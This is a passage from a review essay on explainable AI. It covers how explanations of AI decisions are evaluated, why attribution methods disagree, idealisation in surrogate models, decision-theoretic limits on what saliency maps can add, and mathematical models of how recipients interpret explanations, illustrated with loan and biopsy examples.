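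Merry and colleagues' hard case is a linear formula with 10,000 features. Each feature is trivial to annotate, and one more annotation could truthfully state that all 10,000 contributions are added together. They grant that this explanation is well-formed, but reject it because most audiences would learn nothing from it. They would accept a version that sorted the features into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medicines, if such groups existed. The 10,000-feature explanation therefore meets the formal conditions and fails only the informal requirement that an audience understand it.

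They also argue that densely connected neural networks fail the test. A small network with layers of 4, 16, 16 and 1 units has 336 connections, so there are 2³³⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, sets of connections that might form a meaningful part. They consider searching that many sets intractable. The number alone doesn't show this, since a road map also has an astronomical number of routes and a satnav finds the shortest in seconds. An AI model that fails the test may still be explainable, because they present the test as sufficient for explainability but not necessary.

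Zhong proposes a single procedure for producing explanations, which keeps interpreting separate from explaining. Four roles supply evidence: interpreting the data, interpreting the AI model, recording its outputs and running any extra analysis. A fifth role selects from that evidence and presents it to the recipient without adding new claims. For the attributions in the table, an analyst would record who the average applicant is, note the score of 2, calculate the shares and perhaps draw a bar chart. Each claim comes with a note of its source and assumptions, so the notes for the counterfactual about debts would show that nobody had checked whether the applicant could reduce his debts without touching his savings.

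Zhong states that fitting a method into this scheme doesn't show that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them. Zhong also tested the scheme against two rival frameworks on only three methods, chosen for their variety. Zhong coded all three alone, so it is unclear whether a second analyst would have filled in the records the same way.

For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if it leaves the recipient with a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the AI model's behaviour don't contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary. They think people understand behaviour in terms of what mattered in the situation, how the actor represented it and what would have happened otherwise, and that people guess at any of these that an explanation leaves out. In one of their examples, an AI model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever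 had!" as positive, and a highlight marks the phrase that mattered. One reader may suppose that the AI model responded to a country, and another that it responded to a type of food.

The applicant could make a similar mistake with the bank's second attribution, which gives income a share of 0. He might conclude that income doesn't matter, until he met someone with the same savings and debts who earned £140,000 and got a loan. Jacovi and colleagues see explanation as a process in which the recipient finds a contradiction, asks again and revises his mental model, so they would not count this as a final failure.

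But an applicant usually sees only one decision, and almost any explanation is consistent with one decision. Jacovi and colleagues accept that coherence depends on how long somebody searches for contradictions, and they let society or regulators decide how long the search should last. Coherence is a demanding test for a developer who can run thousands of cases, but a very weak one for the applicant unless the bank lets him try other numbers.

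In the notation c = R(e, b), Merry and colleagues set conditions on the explanation e, Zhong records how an analyst produced that explanation, and Jacovi and colleagues judge the conclusion c. None gives a formula for R, and all three leave the recipient's background b to be specified for each case.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

The variety of methods would matter less if they gave compatible results. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied their disagreements in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). In the 2024 version, they report that state-of-the-art methods often disagree, and that data scientists often resolve the conflict with ad hoc rules of thumb. They warn that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations for consequential decisions.

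Some disagreements are harmless because the tools measure different things, and a pluralist can explain many conflicts in this way. LIME would give the applicant's savings a weight of +1, because more savings would raise his score. The attribution that compares him with an average applicant gives them −1, because he has less than the average. A data scientist who saw both numbers might wrongly think that one tool was broken.

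Pluralism doesn't resolve disagreements between methods that are meant to measure the same thing. If two programs estimate shares for the same applicant against the same background population and get different answers, at least one of them is inaccurate. Even when different answers are all correct, the bank can choose the one that suits it. To hide how much income matters, for example, it could compare each applicant only with people who earn the same, and every attribution would correctly show income as 0.

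Researchers have tried to settle such conflicts by measuring which explanation is more faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared these measures on classification problems with tabular data and found that they also disagree with one another. A data scientist who can't choose between two attributions may therefore also be unable to choose a measure for comparing them. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, Fleisher called the tendency of XAI methods to disagree one of their biggest problems.

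### Fleisher on idealisation

Some critics object to surrogates even when the surrogates agree with one another. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has written that explanations of opaque AI models "must be wrong", since a surrogate that matched the original perfectly could replace it. Boris Babic and colleagues call what people get from such explanations "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs the objection in three steps. First, a surrogate computes a different function from the AI model and sometimes gives different predictions. Second, anything with both of these defects probably doesn't provide much understanding. Third, surrogates therefore probably don't provide much understanding.

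Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but denies that these defects prevent understanding, because many scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but a student who learns the law still understands gases better. A more extreme example is the mathematical model biologists use to explain why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. It treats the sharing as a strategy of returning favours, and it assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would hide the pattern.

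Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealisations, and Fleisher finds three benefits in the ones LIME uses. A linear formula is simple enough for a person to follow. LIME also shows which factors made no important difference by setting them to zero, for instance by greying out the irrelevant parts of a picture. And it concentrates on small changes to the input, which are the changes an applicant is most likely to be able to make. On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation and can use its information about causes. Since understanding comes in degrees, a partly false explanation can provide a good deal of it.

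A small change to the bank's AI model shows both the strength of this argument and the danger. Suppose that savings count only up to £40,000, so that the score becomes

score = 0.5 × income + min(savings, 4) − 2 × debts

The applicant still scores 2. Using copies of him with savings close to £20,000, LIME would still produce a formula in which each £10,000 of savings adds a point. From this he would correctly learn that more savings would help and that debts hurt twice as much. By Fleisher's standard, he would understand something real about the refusal. But if he then saved another £30,000, the surrogate would predict a score of 5, whereas the AI model would give him 4 and the bank would refuse him again.

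Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, and competent users don't believe that molecules never interact. The applicant has no such knowledge of the surrogate model. Fleisher's account of flagging relies on a competent user recognising that a value is flagrantly false, but a zero on a bank's bar chart doesn't look false to a customer. The emphasis on small changes doesn't suit this applicant either, because the smallest single change that would get him the loan is cutting his debts by £15,000.

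Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also observes that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but asks how to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Deception need not be deliberate, and Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some of it to the limits of the methods and to people's cognitive biases. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much, and that this leaves them vulnerable to output that follows the field's own advice on good explanation. They demonstrated the problem in a user study.

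Fleisher's conclusion survives most of these problems because he claims only that nothing in principle stops surrogates from providing understanding. He concedes that current methods disagree with each other and that some are easy to manipulate. His argument answers critics who hold that a surrogate can never do better than "ersatz understanding", but it doesn't show that the surrogate a particular bank gives a particular customer provides understanding. The bank could make its explanation safer by adding that the figure for savings holds only up to £40,000. To find that limit, somebody would have to test the AI model on people with much larger savings, and a method that concentrates on small changes gives them no reason to run that test.

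## What can an explanation tell an ideal reasoner?

An ideal reasoner who had the bank's formula would need no further explanation of the refusal. Two groups of researchers have proved more general versions of this claim. Both assume a recipient who makes perfect use of her information, and ask what an explanation could add to it. Their results limit what the explanation e can do alone, so any further benefit has to come through the recipient's background b.

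### The rational benchmark

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) treat an explanation as information for making a decision, and measure its worth by how much better the decisions turn out. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) is a revised version with the same title.

They first define a decision task. It consists of the possible states of the world s, the actions a open to the person, a utility function u(a, s) that scores each action in each state, and a signal v, the information she has when she chooses. A probability distribution p(v, s) gives how often each signal and state occur together.

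Suppose a doctor has to decide which patients should have a biopsy. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. Hullman and colleagues use payoffs of this form, but the numbers here are invented. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have the disease. A doctor who knew only that would average 0.3 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the baseline, the best average she could achieve, is 0.5.

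Now suppose that each patient has a scan. It shows a shadow in 300 patients, of whom 240 have the disease, a risk of 0.8. Of the 700 with clear scans, 60 have it, a risk of about 0.086. A biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.5, so the best policy is to order one for every patient with a shadow and leave the others alone. The average score is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

The general formula for this best score is

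R\*(v) = Σ p(v) × max over a of [ Σ p(s | v) × u(a, s) ]

where the first sum runs over all signals and the second over all states. For each signal, an ideal agent works out how probable each state is and takes the action with the highest expected score. The formula averages the results. Hullman and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. (The asterisk distinguishes it from the recipient model R(e, b).) Nobody who has only that signal can beat it on average. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 0.09, is the value of the information in the scan. A test that never made a mistake would raise the score to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

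### Why a saliency map leaves the benchmark unchanged

Suppose the hospital buys an AI model that reads the scan x and makes a prediction ŷ, along with a method m that computes a saliency map from the two, so that e = m(x, ŷ). The theorem is that the map cannot raise the benchmark of an agent who already has the scan and the prediction:

R\*(x, ŷ, e) = R\*(x, ŷ)

The proof uses two ideal agents. Ada sees the scan, the prediction and the map, and Ben sees only the scan and the prediction. Ada must do at least as well as Ben, since she can ignore the map and act as he would. Ben must also do at least as well as Ada, because he can compute the map from the scan and the prediction and then act as she would. Their scores are therefore equal.

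Hullman and colleagues derive the same equality from a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a "garbling" of another if you could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the state of the world, for instance by blurring it or discarding part of it. Blackwell showed that a garbling is not more useful than the original in any decision problem. The map is a garbling of the scan and the prediction, so it adds nothing to them, whatever the payoffs are.

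In the example, Ada and Ben both score 0.59. The map doesn't help an ideal agent divide the 300 patients with shadows into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. If the map differs between two patients, so does the scan or the prediction, and she has already taken that difference into account. The AI model itself doesn't help her either, because its prediction is computed from the scan and she already knows what every scan implies.

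The proof applies only if the agent has everything used to produce the explanation. If the AI model also used last year's scan, which the doctor has never seen, a map of that scan could give even an ideal doctor new information.

### Three values of an explanation

Real doctors do not know what every scan implies, and they may need help to see what is in front of them. A map that is worth nothing to Ada could therefore be worth a good deal to them. How much depends on how they would have decided without it:

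| Doctor | Score without the map | Gain if the map enables her to act on every shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 0.59 | 0 |
| Recognises half the shadows | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| Leaves everyone alone | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Orders a biopsy for everyone | 0.3 | 0.29 |

Hullman and colleagues define three values that a researcher can estimate. The theoretic value is the benchmark with the case information minus the baseline, or 0.09 in the example. It measures how much there is to gain from telling patients apart, so a researcher can calculate it before recruiting participants. If it is close to zero, there is little reason to expect an explanation to help.

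The human-complementary value takes account of what the doctor already knows. It is the improvement in an ideal agent's score when the agent sees the scans as well as the doctor's own judgements, rather than the judgements alone. For the doctor who recognises half the shadows, it is 0.59 − 0.545 = 0.045.

The behavioural value is how much an explanation improves real people's performance. Researchers estimate it with a controlled experiment that compares people who see the explanation with people who see everything except the explanation. It can be larger than the theoretic value if people do worse than the baseline without the explanation, like the doctor who orders a biopsy for everyone. It can also be negative. Suppose the doctor who recognises half the shadows sees a marked region on every scan and takes each one for a sign of disease. She will order a biopsy for everyone, and her score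 will fall from 0.545 to 0.3.

All three values depend on the payoffs. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.85, no biopsy would be worthwhile and the scan's theoretic value would be zero. If it scored 0.05, a biopsy would be worthwhile even for patients with clear scans, and the value would again be zero. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman complains that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. A doctor who thought her job was to miss nobody might order a biopsy for everyone and be judged incompetent under a rule she hadn't been told about.

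Hullman also points out that, for explanations computed from the AI model and its input, the task sets the limit on performance. A better method of drawing saliency maps might help doctors get closer to 0.59, but not past it. This may explain some of the disappointing results of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, because even a good explanation can't help much when the task leaves little room for improvement.

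In the first version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues applied the definitions to estimates of house prices. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material improved an ideal agent's estimates by 24.2% in mean absolute percentage error if the agent otherwise knew only the general spread of prices, and by 9% if it had already seen a person's estimate. The people's estimates evidently already contained much of that information.

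Their medical example uses chest X-rays from a large set of hospital records. The state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, which they determined from two blood tests. They inferred each radiologist's decision by applying rules to the findings in the radiologist's written report. They then trained an AI model to predict the condition from the X-ray, and explained its predictions with saliency maps and similar cases. From these data they estimated how often each signal occurs with each state, which the benchmark requires.

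Such estimates are harder to make for pictures than for the two kinds of scan in the biopsy example. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent who looked up earlier patients with exactly the same image would find only one and appear certain of the answer. Hullman and colleagues therefore sort the images into groups of similar ones and check that the benchmark still holds on images they had set aside. This benchmark is for an agent who knows only which group an image belongs to, so a radiologist who noticed finer details might exceed it. The radiologists also wrote their reports without seeing the explanations, so the behavioural value cannot be estimated from the records.

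Some people doubt that explanations serve only to improve decisions. When Hullman presented the approach on a statistics blog, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader replied that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a decision may reasonably refuse to rely on an AI model she can't review, even an accurate one. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. They would do worse by the counsellor's measure, but that measure leaves out something they care about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision problem wrongly.

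### A recipient who knows nothing about the task

Ada knows everything about how scans relate to disease. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, consider what an explanation can do when no one makes any assumption about what the recipient knows. They looked at 32 studies that had measured people's understanding of AI explanations, and found that the measures all concerned one or more of three functions:

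f(x) = the correct answer for the input x
g(x) = the AI model's prediction for x
z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 if they are equal

The third function records the AI model's errors. A person has her own version of each function, fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, and she understands a function to the extent that her version matches it. Simulatability is the match between gᴴ and g. Doctors mostly need a better fᴴ, but a rejected loan applicant may care more about g and z, since he wants to know whether he can appeal.

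The person's versions depend on H, the part of b that holds her task-specific intuitions. For diagnosing prostate cancer, H might include the location of the prostate and the idea that dark areas suggest a tumour. H does not include general abilities, such as telling colours apart, and the intuitions in it may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues draw these quantities as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what, and use it to work out what an explanation could change. Assuming that the explanation derives from g alone and that the recipient can reason perfectly with whatever reaches her, they prove two theorems.

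Theorem 1 covers cases where the recipient can't see the AI model's prediction. An explanation derived from g can then improve her understanding of g, even without assumptions about her intuitions, because it connects her guess at the prediction with g. Without an explanation, the two are unconnected once the input is fixed.

Theorem 2 covers cases where she does see the prediction. Unless she has relevant intuitions, an explanation derived from g alone cannot improve her understanding of f or z beyond what the prediction already has. If she already knows the correct answer, as people do when they label everyday objects, she can tell whether the AI model is wrong by comparing the prediction with that answer. If she doesn't know it, the explanation carries no information about the correct answer that was not already in the input and g. Since the theorem also assumes that the prediction is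 the best g can give, she can do no better than follow it.

Their example is an alien who has to sort news articles by topic but understands no human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the AI model has classed as sport. The alien learns that the AI model associates this string of symbols with that category, so its gᴴ improves. But it does not know what sport is or whether the AI model is right. If the AI model classifies 80 out of 100 articles correctly, the alien will also get 80 right by copying it, and the highlights will not show which 20 to change.

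Chen and colleagues state as a corollary that where people do not already know the answers, a person and an AI model together can outperform both of them separately only if the person has useful intuitions. For example, LIME explanations showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow. Suppose such a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and its saliency map marks the snow in all 20 mistakes and in 5 of the correct cases. A person who knows that snow does not make an animal a wolf could reverse those 25 predictions, losing 5 correct answers and gaining 20, for a total of 95.

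Intuition can also mislead. An AI model trained to detect fake hotel reviews relied on the word "Chicago", which most people would think is irrelevant. The word was useful because the fakes in the data came from workers paid to write about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend to mention the city rather than a particular street. Someone who rejected every prediction based on "Chicago" would often be wrong. But if the explanation led her to work out why the word matters, she would have a better H for the next review.

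### An experiment on removing intuitions

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove people's intuitions. They asked 242 people in the United States to judge whether each of eight other people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each of the eight was either in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with a middle-school education. Participants saw a prediction and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered most. The researchers chose both themselves instead of using a real AI model. For 136 participants, the profiles showed education and age. The other 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B", each with a number between 0 and 1.

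People who saw the anonymous features agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the others (p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions tend to rely on the AI model.

That conclusion depends on the choice of predictions. The researchers had assumed that people think education matters more than age and that income rises with both, and 70 of the 136 participants held these views. Four of the eight predictions contradicted these views, so a participant who held them and ignored the AI model would have agreed with it half the time. These 70 people agreed with the other four predictions about 87% of the time, more often than the anonymous group agreed overall. With different predictions, the people with intuitions might have looked like the more trusting group.

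A comparison within the group of 70 isolates the effect of the explanation better. When the prediction matched their intuitions, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the highlight was on education and 83.57% if it was on age (p = 0.017). Only the highlight changed, so it must have affected their decisions, though modestly. When the prediction went against their intuitions, they agreed only 22% to 25% of the time, but they might have rejected those predictions even without an explanation.

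The anonymous features probably didn't remove every intuition either, because people seem to have assumed that a higher number on an unknown feature means a higher income. An appendix lists this group's agreement for each type of profile as between 39% and 49%, which cannot average 70.64%. These figures are almost certainly standard deviations under the wrong heading. If so, each converts to an agreement rate that matches a whole number of the 106 participants, and the rates average exactly 70.64%. They average about 78% when the highlighted feature and the predicted income were both high or both low, and 64% when one was high and the other low.

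The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly support their theorems, which are about whether people's answers can get closer to the truth.

### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 2 assumes that the explanation derives from g alone, but it is easy to make an explanation that draws on other information. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the AI model has been right on test data when it relied on a particular feature, such as 90% of the time for "Chicago". The recipient would learn something about z from this figure, and even the alien could use it. Explanations by example may also fall outside the theorem. If the alien saw similar articles from the training data along with their correct topics, it would be learning about f directly.

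The assumption that the prediction is the best g can give is less demanding than it sounds, because the best guess can still leave out useful information. Suppose the hospital's AI model labels 300 patients as diseased, 150 with 95% confidence and 150 with 65%, and these figures are accurate. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.7, a doctor who saw only the labels would order a biopsy for all 300, since their average risk is 0.8. A doctor who also saw the confidence would leave the second 150 alone and gain 0.05 for each of them. The confidence comes from g alone, yet it shows where errors are likely, even to someone who can't read a scan. Chen and colleagues could reply that the doctor must first know that the figures are accurate, which is itself knowledge about z. But their proof compares the explanation with everything in the input and g, and a person who sees only a label has much less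 information.

Both theorems also concern one case at a time. A developer looking for faults usually cares more about the AI model's general behaviour than about one output, and she can revise her intuitions as she sees more cases. Chen and colleagues argue informally that the alien could see any number of predictions and explanations and still learn only about g. It would learn about f and z if somebody told it the correct topics afterwards, but that information would come from the answers.

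According to Hullman and colleagues, the ceiling holds only if the person has no relevant knowledge beyond the case information. A doctor in an emergency department hears the patient cough and can ask how long the cough has lasted. If this information helps her tell which shadows are harmless, she could score more than 0.59. The saliency map would still add nothing for an ideal agent who had heard the same cough, but it might draw a real doctor's attention to the shadow that the cough helps to explain.

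### What a model of the recipient needs to contain

A saliency map does not improve Ada's decisions, because she already knows everything she could learn from it about the patient. It does not improve the alien's decisions either, because the alien knows too little to use it. Such explanations help people between these two extremes, so to predict an explanation's effect, we must describe what the recipient knows and how she falls short of an ideal reasoner.

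Hullman and colleagues sketch two ways an agent can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed agent receives a blurred version of the case, like the doctor who recognises half the shadows, and an explanation may give her a clearer view with less effort. A misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but chooses carelessly, perhaps because she is short of time. An explanation may help her judge whether the prediction is correct, for instance if the map marks the region where she would have looked herself. Two doctors, one of each kind, could have the same score without the map and still respond to it differently. Researchers have since fitted Bayesian models to real recipients to find out whether explanations help them.

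Somebody also has to measure what the recipient knows. Chen and colleagues asked their participants four short questions about education, age and income, but that works only for intuitions that people can report. The human-complementary value uses only the doctor's judgements on a set of cases, so she does not have to explain anything. Hullman and colleagues assume that any information she has will eventually show up in those judgements. This is convenient if much of her knowledge is tacit, but a decision about a biopsy is either yes or no. If she orders one for a patient she is nearly certain about and another for a patient she is guessing about, the record will look the same.

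## Can a mathematical model predict what a person takes from an explanation?

A teacher who has to choose between two examples will usually pick the one she expects her pupils to learn more from. Bayesian Teaching is a mathematical version of this habit, and researchers have applied it to explanations of AI models. The explainer, usually a program, starts with a conclusion t that the recipient should reach, such as "the AI model took this picture for a flagpole". It then chooses among the available explanations according to how likely each one is to lead her there:

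T(e | t) = [ L(t | e) × P(e) ] / Σ [ L(t | e′) × P(e′) ]

T is the probability that the explainer (the teacher) selects the explanation e. L is a recipient model that gives the probability that the recipient (the learner) will conclude t after seeing e. P(e) is a preference the designer sets in advance, often to favour simple explanations. The sum runs over all candidate explanations, so the probabilities add up to 1.

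Suppose there are three candidate saliency maps, and L gives them a 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 chance of leading the recipient to "flagpole". If the designer has no preference among the maps, the explainer selects them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. If the first map is so cluttered that the designer gives it a quarter of the weight of the others, the second becomes the most likely choice, at 0.56. The formula does not require t to be true. A bank could use it to find the explanation most likely to convince an applicant that the bank's refusal was fair.

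Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that every method of explanation contains a model of the recipient, even if its designers never stated it. RISE, for example, covers random parts of a picture and marks the pixels that keep the AI model confident in its answer when they are visible. In their analysis, this assumes the recipient reacts to a partly covered picture exactly as the AI model does. LIME assumes a recipient who can work out from the weights of a linear formula where the AI model's decision would change, which few loan applicants could do. A wrong recipient model will produce confusing explanations, so Yang and colleagues want designers to state theirs openly and test it separately from the rest of the method.

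*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports mixed results from an experiment in which people predicted how an AI model had classified pictures, for instance whether it had labelled a barn as a barn or a flagpole. The model had misclassified two thirds of the pictures. One group of 66 people saw example pictures and saliency maps that Bayesian Teaching had selected, and another 76 people saw no explanation. Those without explanations correctly predicted 85% of the model's right answers but only 33% of its mistakes, apparently because they expected it to classify pictures as they would. Those with explanations correctly predicted 79% of the right answers and 44% of the mistakes. Overall, people predicted 55.0% of the classifications correctly with explanations and 49.8% without, where random guessing would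 give 50%.

The recipient model in that experiment was a slightly altered copy of the image classifier. There was little reason to expect it to resemble a person, and its predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers, as Yang and colleagues acknowledged a year later. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) extends the general idea to an agent that acts over time, such as a robot. The agent picks the saliency map that would best convey its plan to a modelled observer, or that would avoid suggesting a different plan.

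### A theory of how people read saliency maps

The 2022 theory of Yang and colleagues replaces the altered classifier with a person who expects the AI model to judge as she does, and who compares its saliency map with the one she would have drawn. Bayes' rule combines her expectation with this comparison. If x is a picture, e is the map and c is a label that the AI model may have given the picture, the recipient's belief after seeing the map is

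P(c | e, x) = [ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ] / Σ [ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x) ]

The sum runs over the labels she is choosing between. P(c | x), the prior, is how probable she thinks each label is before she sees the map. The other term, the likelihood, is high if the map looks like the one she would have drawn to justify the label c:

p(e | c, x) ∝ exp(−k × (1 − similarity))

To calculate the similarity, they multiply the two maps together pixel by pixel, add up the results and divide by the product of the maps' overall sizes. The similarity is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all. In a picture with four pixels, if the AI model's map marked the first two and the recipient's drawing marked the second and third, the similarity would be 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise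 from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. The number k controls how steep the decline is.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and the recipient has to decide whether the AI model called it a toaster or a quill. (The pair of labels comes from one of the trials in the study, but the numbers are invented.) Her prior is 0.7 for toaster and 0.3 for quill, and k is 4. The saliency map marks a thin, feathery shape at the edge of the picture. Its similarity to the map she would draw for a toaster is 0.2, and to the one she would draw for a quill, 0.8. The two products are then

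Toaster: 0.7 × exp(−4 × 0.8) = 0.7 × 0.0408 = 0.0285
Quill: 0.3 × exp(−4 × 0.2) = 0.3 × 0.4493 = 0.1348

Her new belief in quill is 0.1348 / (0.1348 + 0.0285), or about 0.83, so the map has changed her answer from "toaster" to "quill". If k were 1, the same map would raise her belief only to 0.44, and she would still answer "toaster".

With two labels, the result depends only on the prior, on k and on the difference between the two similarities. A map that resembles neither of her drawings, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.1, has no effect, just like a map that resembles both, with 0.9 and 0.9. This prediction is questionable because if the map marked an empty patch of wall, a real person might well suspect that the AI model had gone wrong and switch to "quill".

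### How well the theory did

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, of which the AI model had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants judged which of two labels the model had given each image. A group of 41 people saw only the images, and their average answers served as the prior. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps, and the researchers used the theory to predict their answers. The drawings came from two further groups. One group, of 65 people, outlined the object that was actually in the image, and the other, of 72, marked the regions they thought "the robot" had looked at when it gave the other label.

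The theory's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86 across the images. The researchers had registered six hypotheses in advance, and the data supported all of them, but this correlation was not among the planned analyses. It is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from the prior. According to the researchers' regression, people who saw no maps predicted the AI model's answer about 86% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. With maps, the figures were about 83% and 47%, and the theory predicted 84% and 45%. People's answers already differed between the two kinds of image without maps, so a version of the theory that ignored the maps would probably also correlate well with the answers, though the researchers do not report that correlation.

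The full theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the version that ignores the maps (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). That version predicts that the maps change nothing, so its error on each image is the change that the map produced. The share of people who predicted the AI model's answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies a mean squared error of about 0.08² + 0.17² = 0.035. The full theory therefore removed about two fifths of that error, and the typical error fell from about 19 percentage points to about 15. Some of the remaining error must be chance, since only 46 people judged each image with its map.

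That is a real improvement, and the form of the theory seems to matter. Replacing Shepard's steadily falling curve with one that rises and falls raised the error by 0.015 over the full theory's, which is about as bad as ignoring the maps. Using a cruder measure of similarity, based on raw pixel differences, raised it by 0.005. On 33 of the 89 images, the map made people worse at predicting the AI model, and the full theory captured these declines as well as the improvements.

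The theory predicts what share of a crowd will choose a label, because both the prior and the drawings are averages. If half the participants would mark a toaster's slots and the other half its lever, the average drawing would mark both, which no participant would have done. The study also made people look more alike than they are by excluding anyone whose drawings were too far from the consensus. This rule was meant to remove careless participants, but it excluded 95 of the 160 people who outlined the real objects, some of whom may have been paying attention and seen the picture differently.

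The restriction to two labels is another limit, since the theory needs a drawing for every label that the recipient is considering. Researchers also have to collect these drawings for each new image before they can use the theory to make predictions about it. Predicting the answers of 46 people took data from 178 others, so asking the 46 directly would have been less work. Collecting the drawings is worth the effort only if researchers reuse them, for example to compare many methods of making saliency maps for the same 89 images.

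### A recipient with her own vocabulary

A saliency map, like the highlighted phrase in the restaurant review, doesn't show exactly what the AI model responded to. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a map that marks a red sports car. The model may have responded to the colour, the sportiness or the car itself. In the saliency-map theory, two people who outlined the same region for different reasons would count as the same recipient.

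Concept-based explanations avoid this ambiguity only if the AI model's concepts match the recipient's. Marconato and colleagues define this requirement precisely. They describe the recipient and the AI model as two observers of the same world, each of which turns what it observes into a set of variables. The recipient's variables are her concepts, the things she has names for. Her concepts needn't match the causes of what she sees. Most people can tell that an apple is red without knowing the biology of ripening.

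To find out whether the AI model's variables deserve the recipient's names, they imagine a game of name transfer. The recipient has a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and a display of the AI model's variables. She turns a knob and watches what moves. Suppose the pictures show coloured polygons. The colour knob runs from 1 to 4 (red, yellow, green, blue), and the shape knob sets the number of corners, from 3 to 6. The AI model has two variables, which might behave in any of these ways:

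| Variables | A | B | Effect of turning the colour knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | colour + corners | colour − corners | Both move |
| Disentangled but not aligned | 3, 1, 4, 2 for colours 1, 2, 3, 4 | corners | Only A moves, but it jumps up and down |
| Aligned | 10 × colour | −corners | Only A moves, and it rises steadily |

The entangled variables contain all the information about the polygon, since anyone could recover the colour by adding them and halving the result. But the recipient can't name either one. A red square and a yellow triangle both make A equal to 5, and neither "colour" nor "shape" describes what the two polygons have in common.

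Variables are disentangled if each one depends on at most one of the recipient's concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that disentanglement isn't enough to make variables interpretable, though many researchers have assumed it is, because the link between a concept and its variable can still be arbitrarily complicated. In the middle row, the recipient can see that A has something to do with colour, but if she knew only its values for red, yellow and blue, she could not guess that green gives the highest one. Alignment also requires the variable, on average, to move steadily in one direction as the concept increases. It may rise or fall, so B in the bottom row can still be called "shape".

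The game also helps to explain concept leakage, in which a variable that should represent one concept carries information about another. Suppose a developer trains B to record the number of corners, but it records corners + colour/10, so its value for a green square is 4.3. A recipient would round this to 4 and call the variable "shape". A later step in the AI model that accepts only green and blue polygons could use the colour encoded in the decimal place, but the explanation would attribute the decision to shape.

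They measure leakage by how much a variable improves the best possible prediction of something it should carry no information about. If all four colours are equally common, someone who can't see B can only give "green or blue" a probability of one half, which scores log₂(1/2) = −1 bit. Someone who can see the decimal place can give the right answer a probability of 1, which scores log₂(1) = 0. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. They prove that aligned variables have no leakage.

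Training an AI model on correctly labelled concepts does not guarantee alignment. In one experiment, a model learnt to record the shape and size of small figures that always appeared in the middle of the picture. When the figures moved towards the corners, researchers could predict their position from the variables for shape and size.

The definition becomes less exact when the recipient's concepts are more complicated. Some concepts affect each other. Heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, for example, and the AI model's variables should then change together in the same way. Other concepts form natural groups. An AI model may record an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates, and a person could still follow it, but a group that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would confuse her. Marconato and colleagues require that she be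 able to anticipate how the variables in a group will respond. They accept that this depends on her knowledge and cognitive limits, and suggest user studies to find out whether she can. They also leave open what she will conclude once she has the right names. Their framework describes part of the recipient's background b, whereas the saliency-map theory is a formula for R.

### Gist and detail

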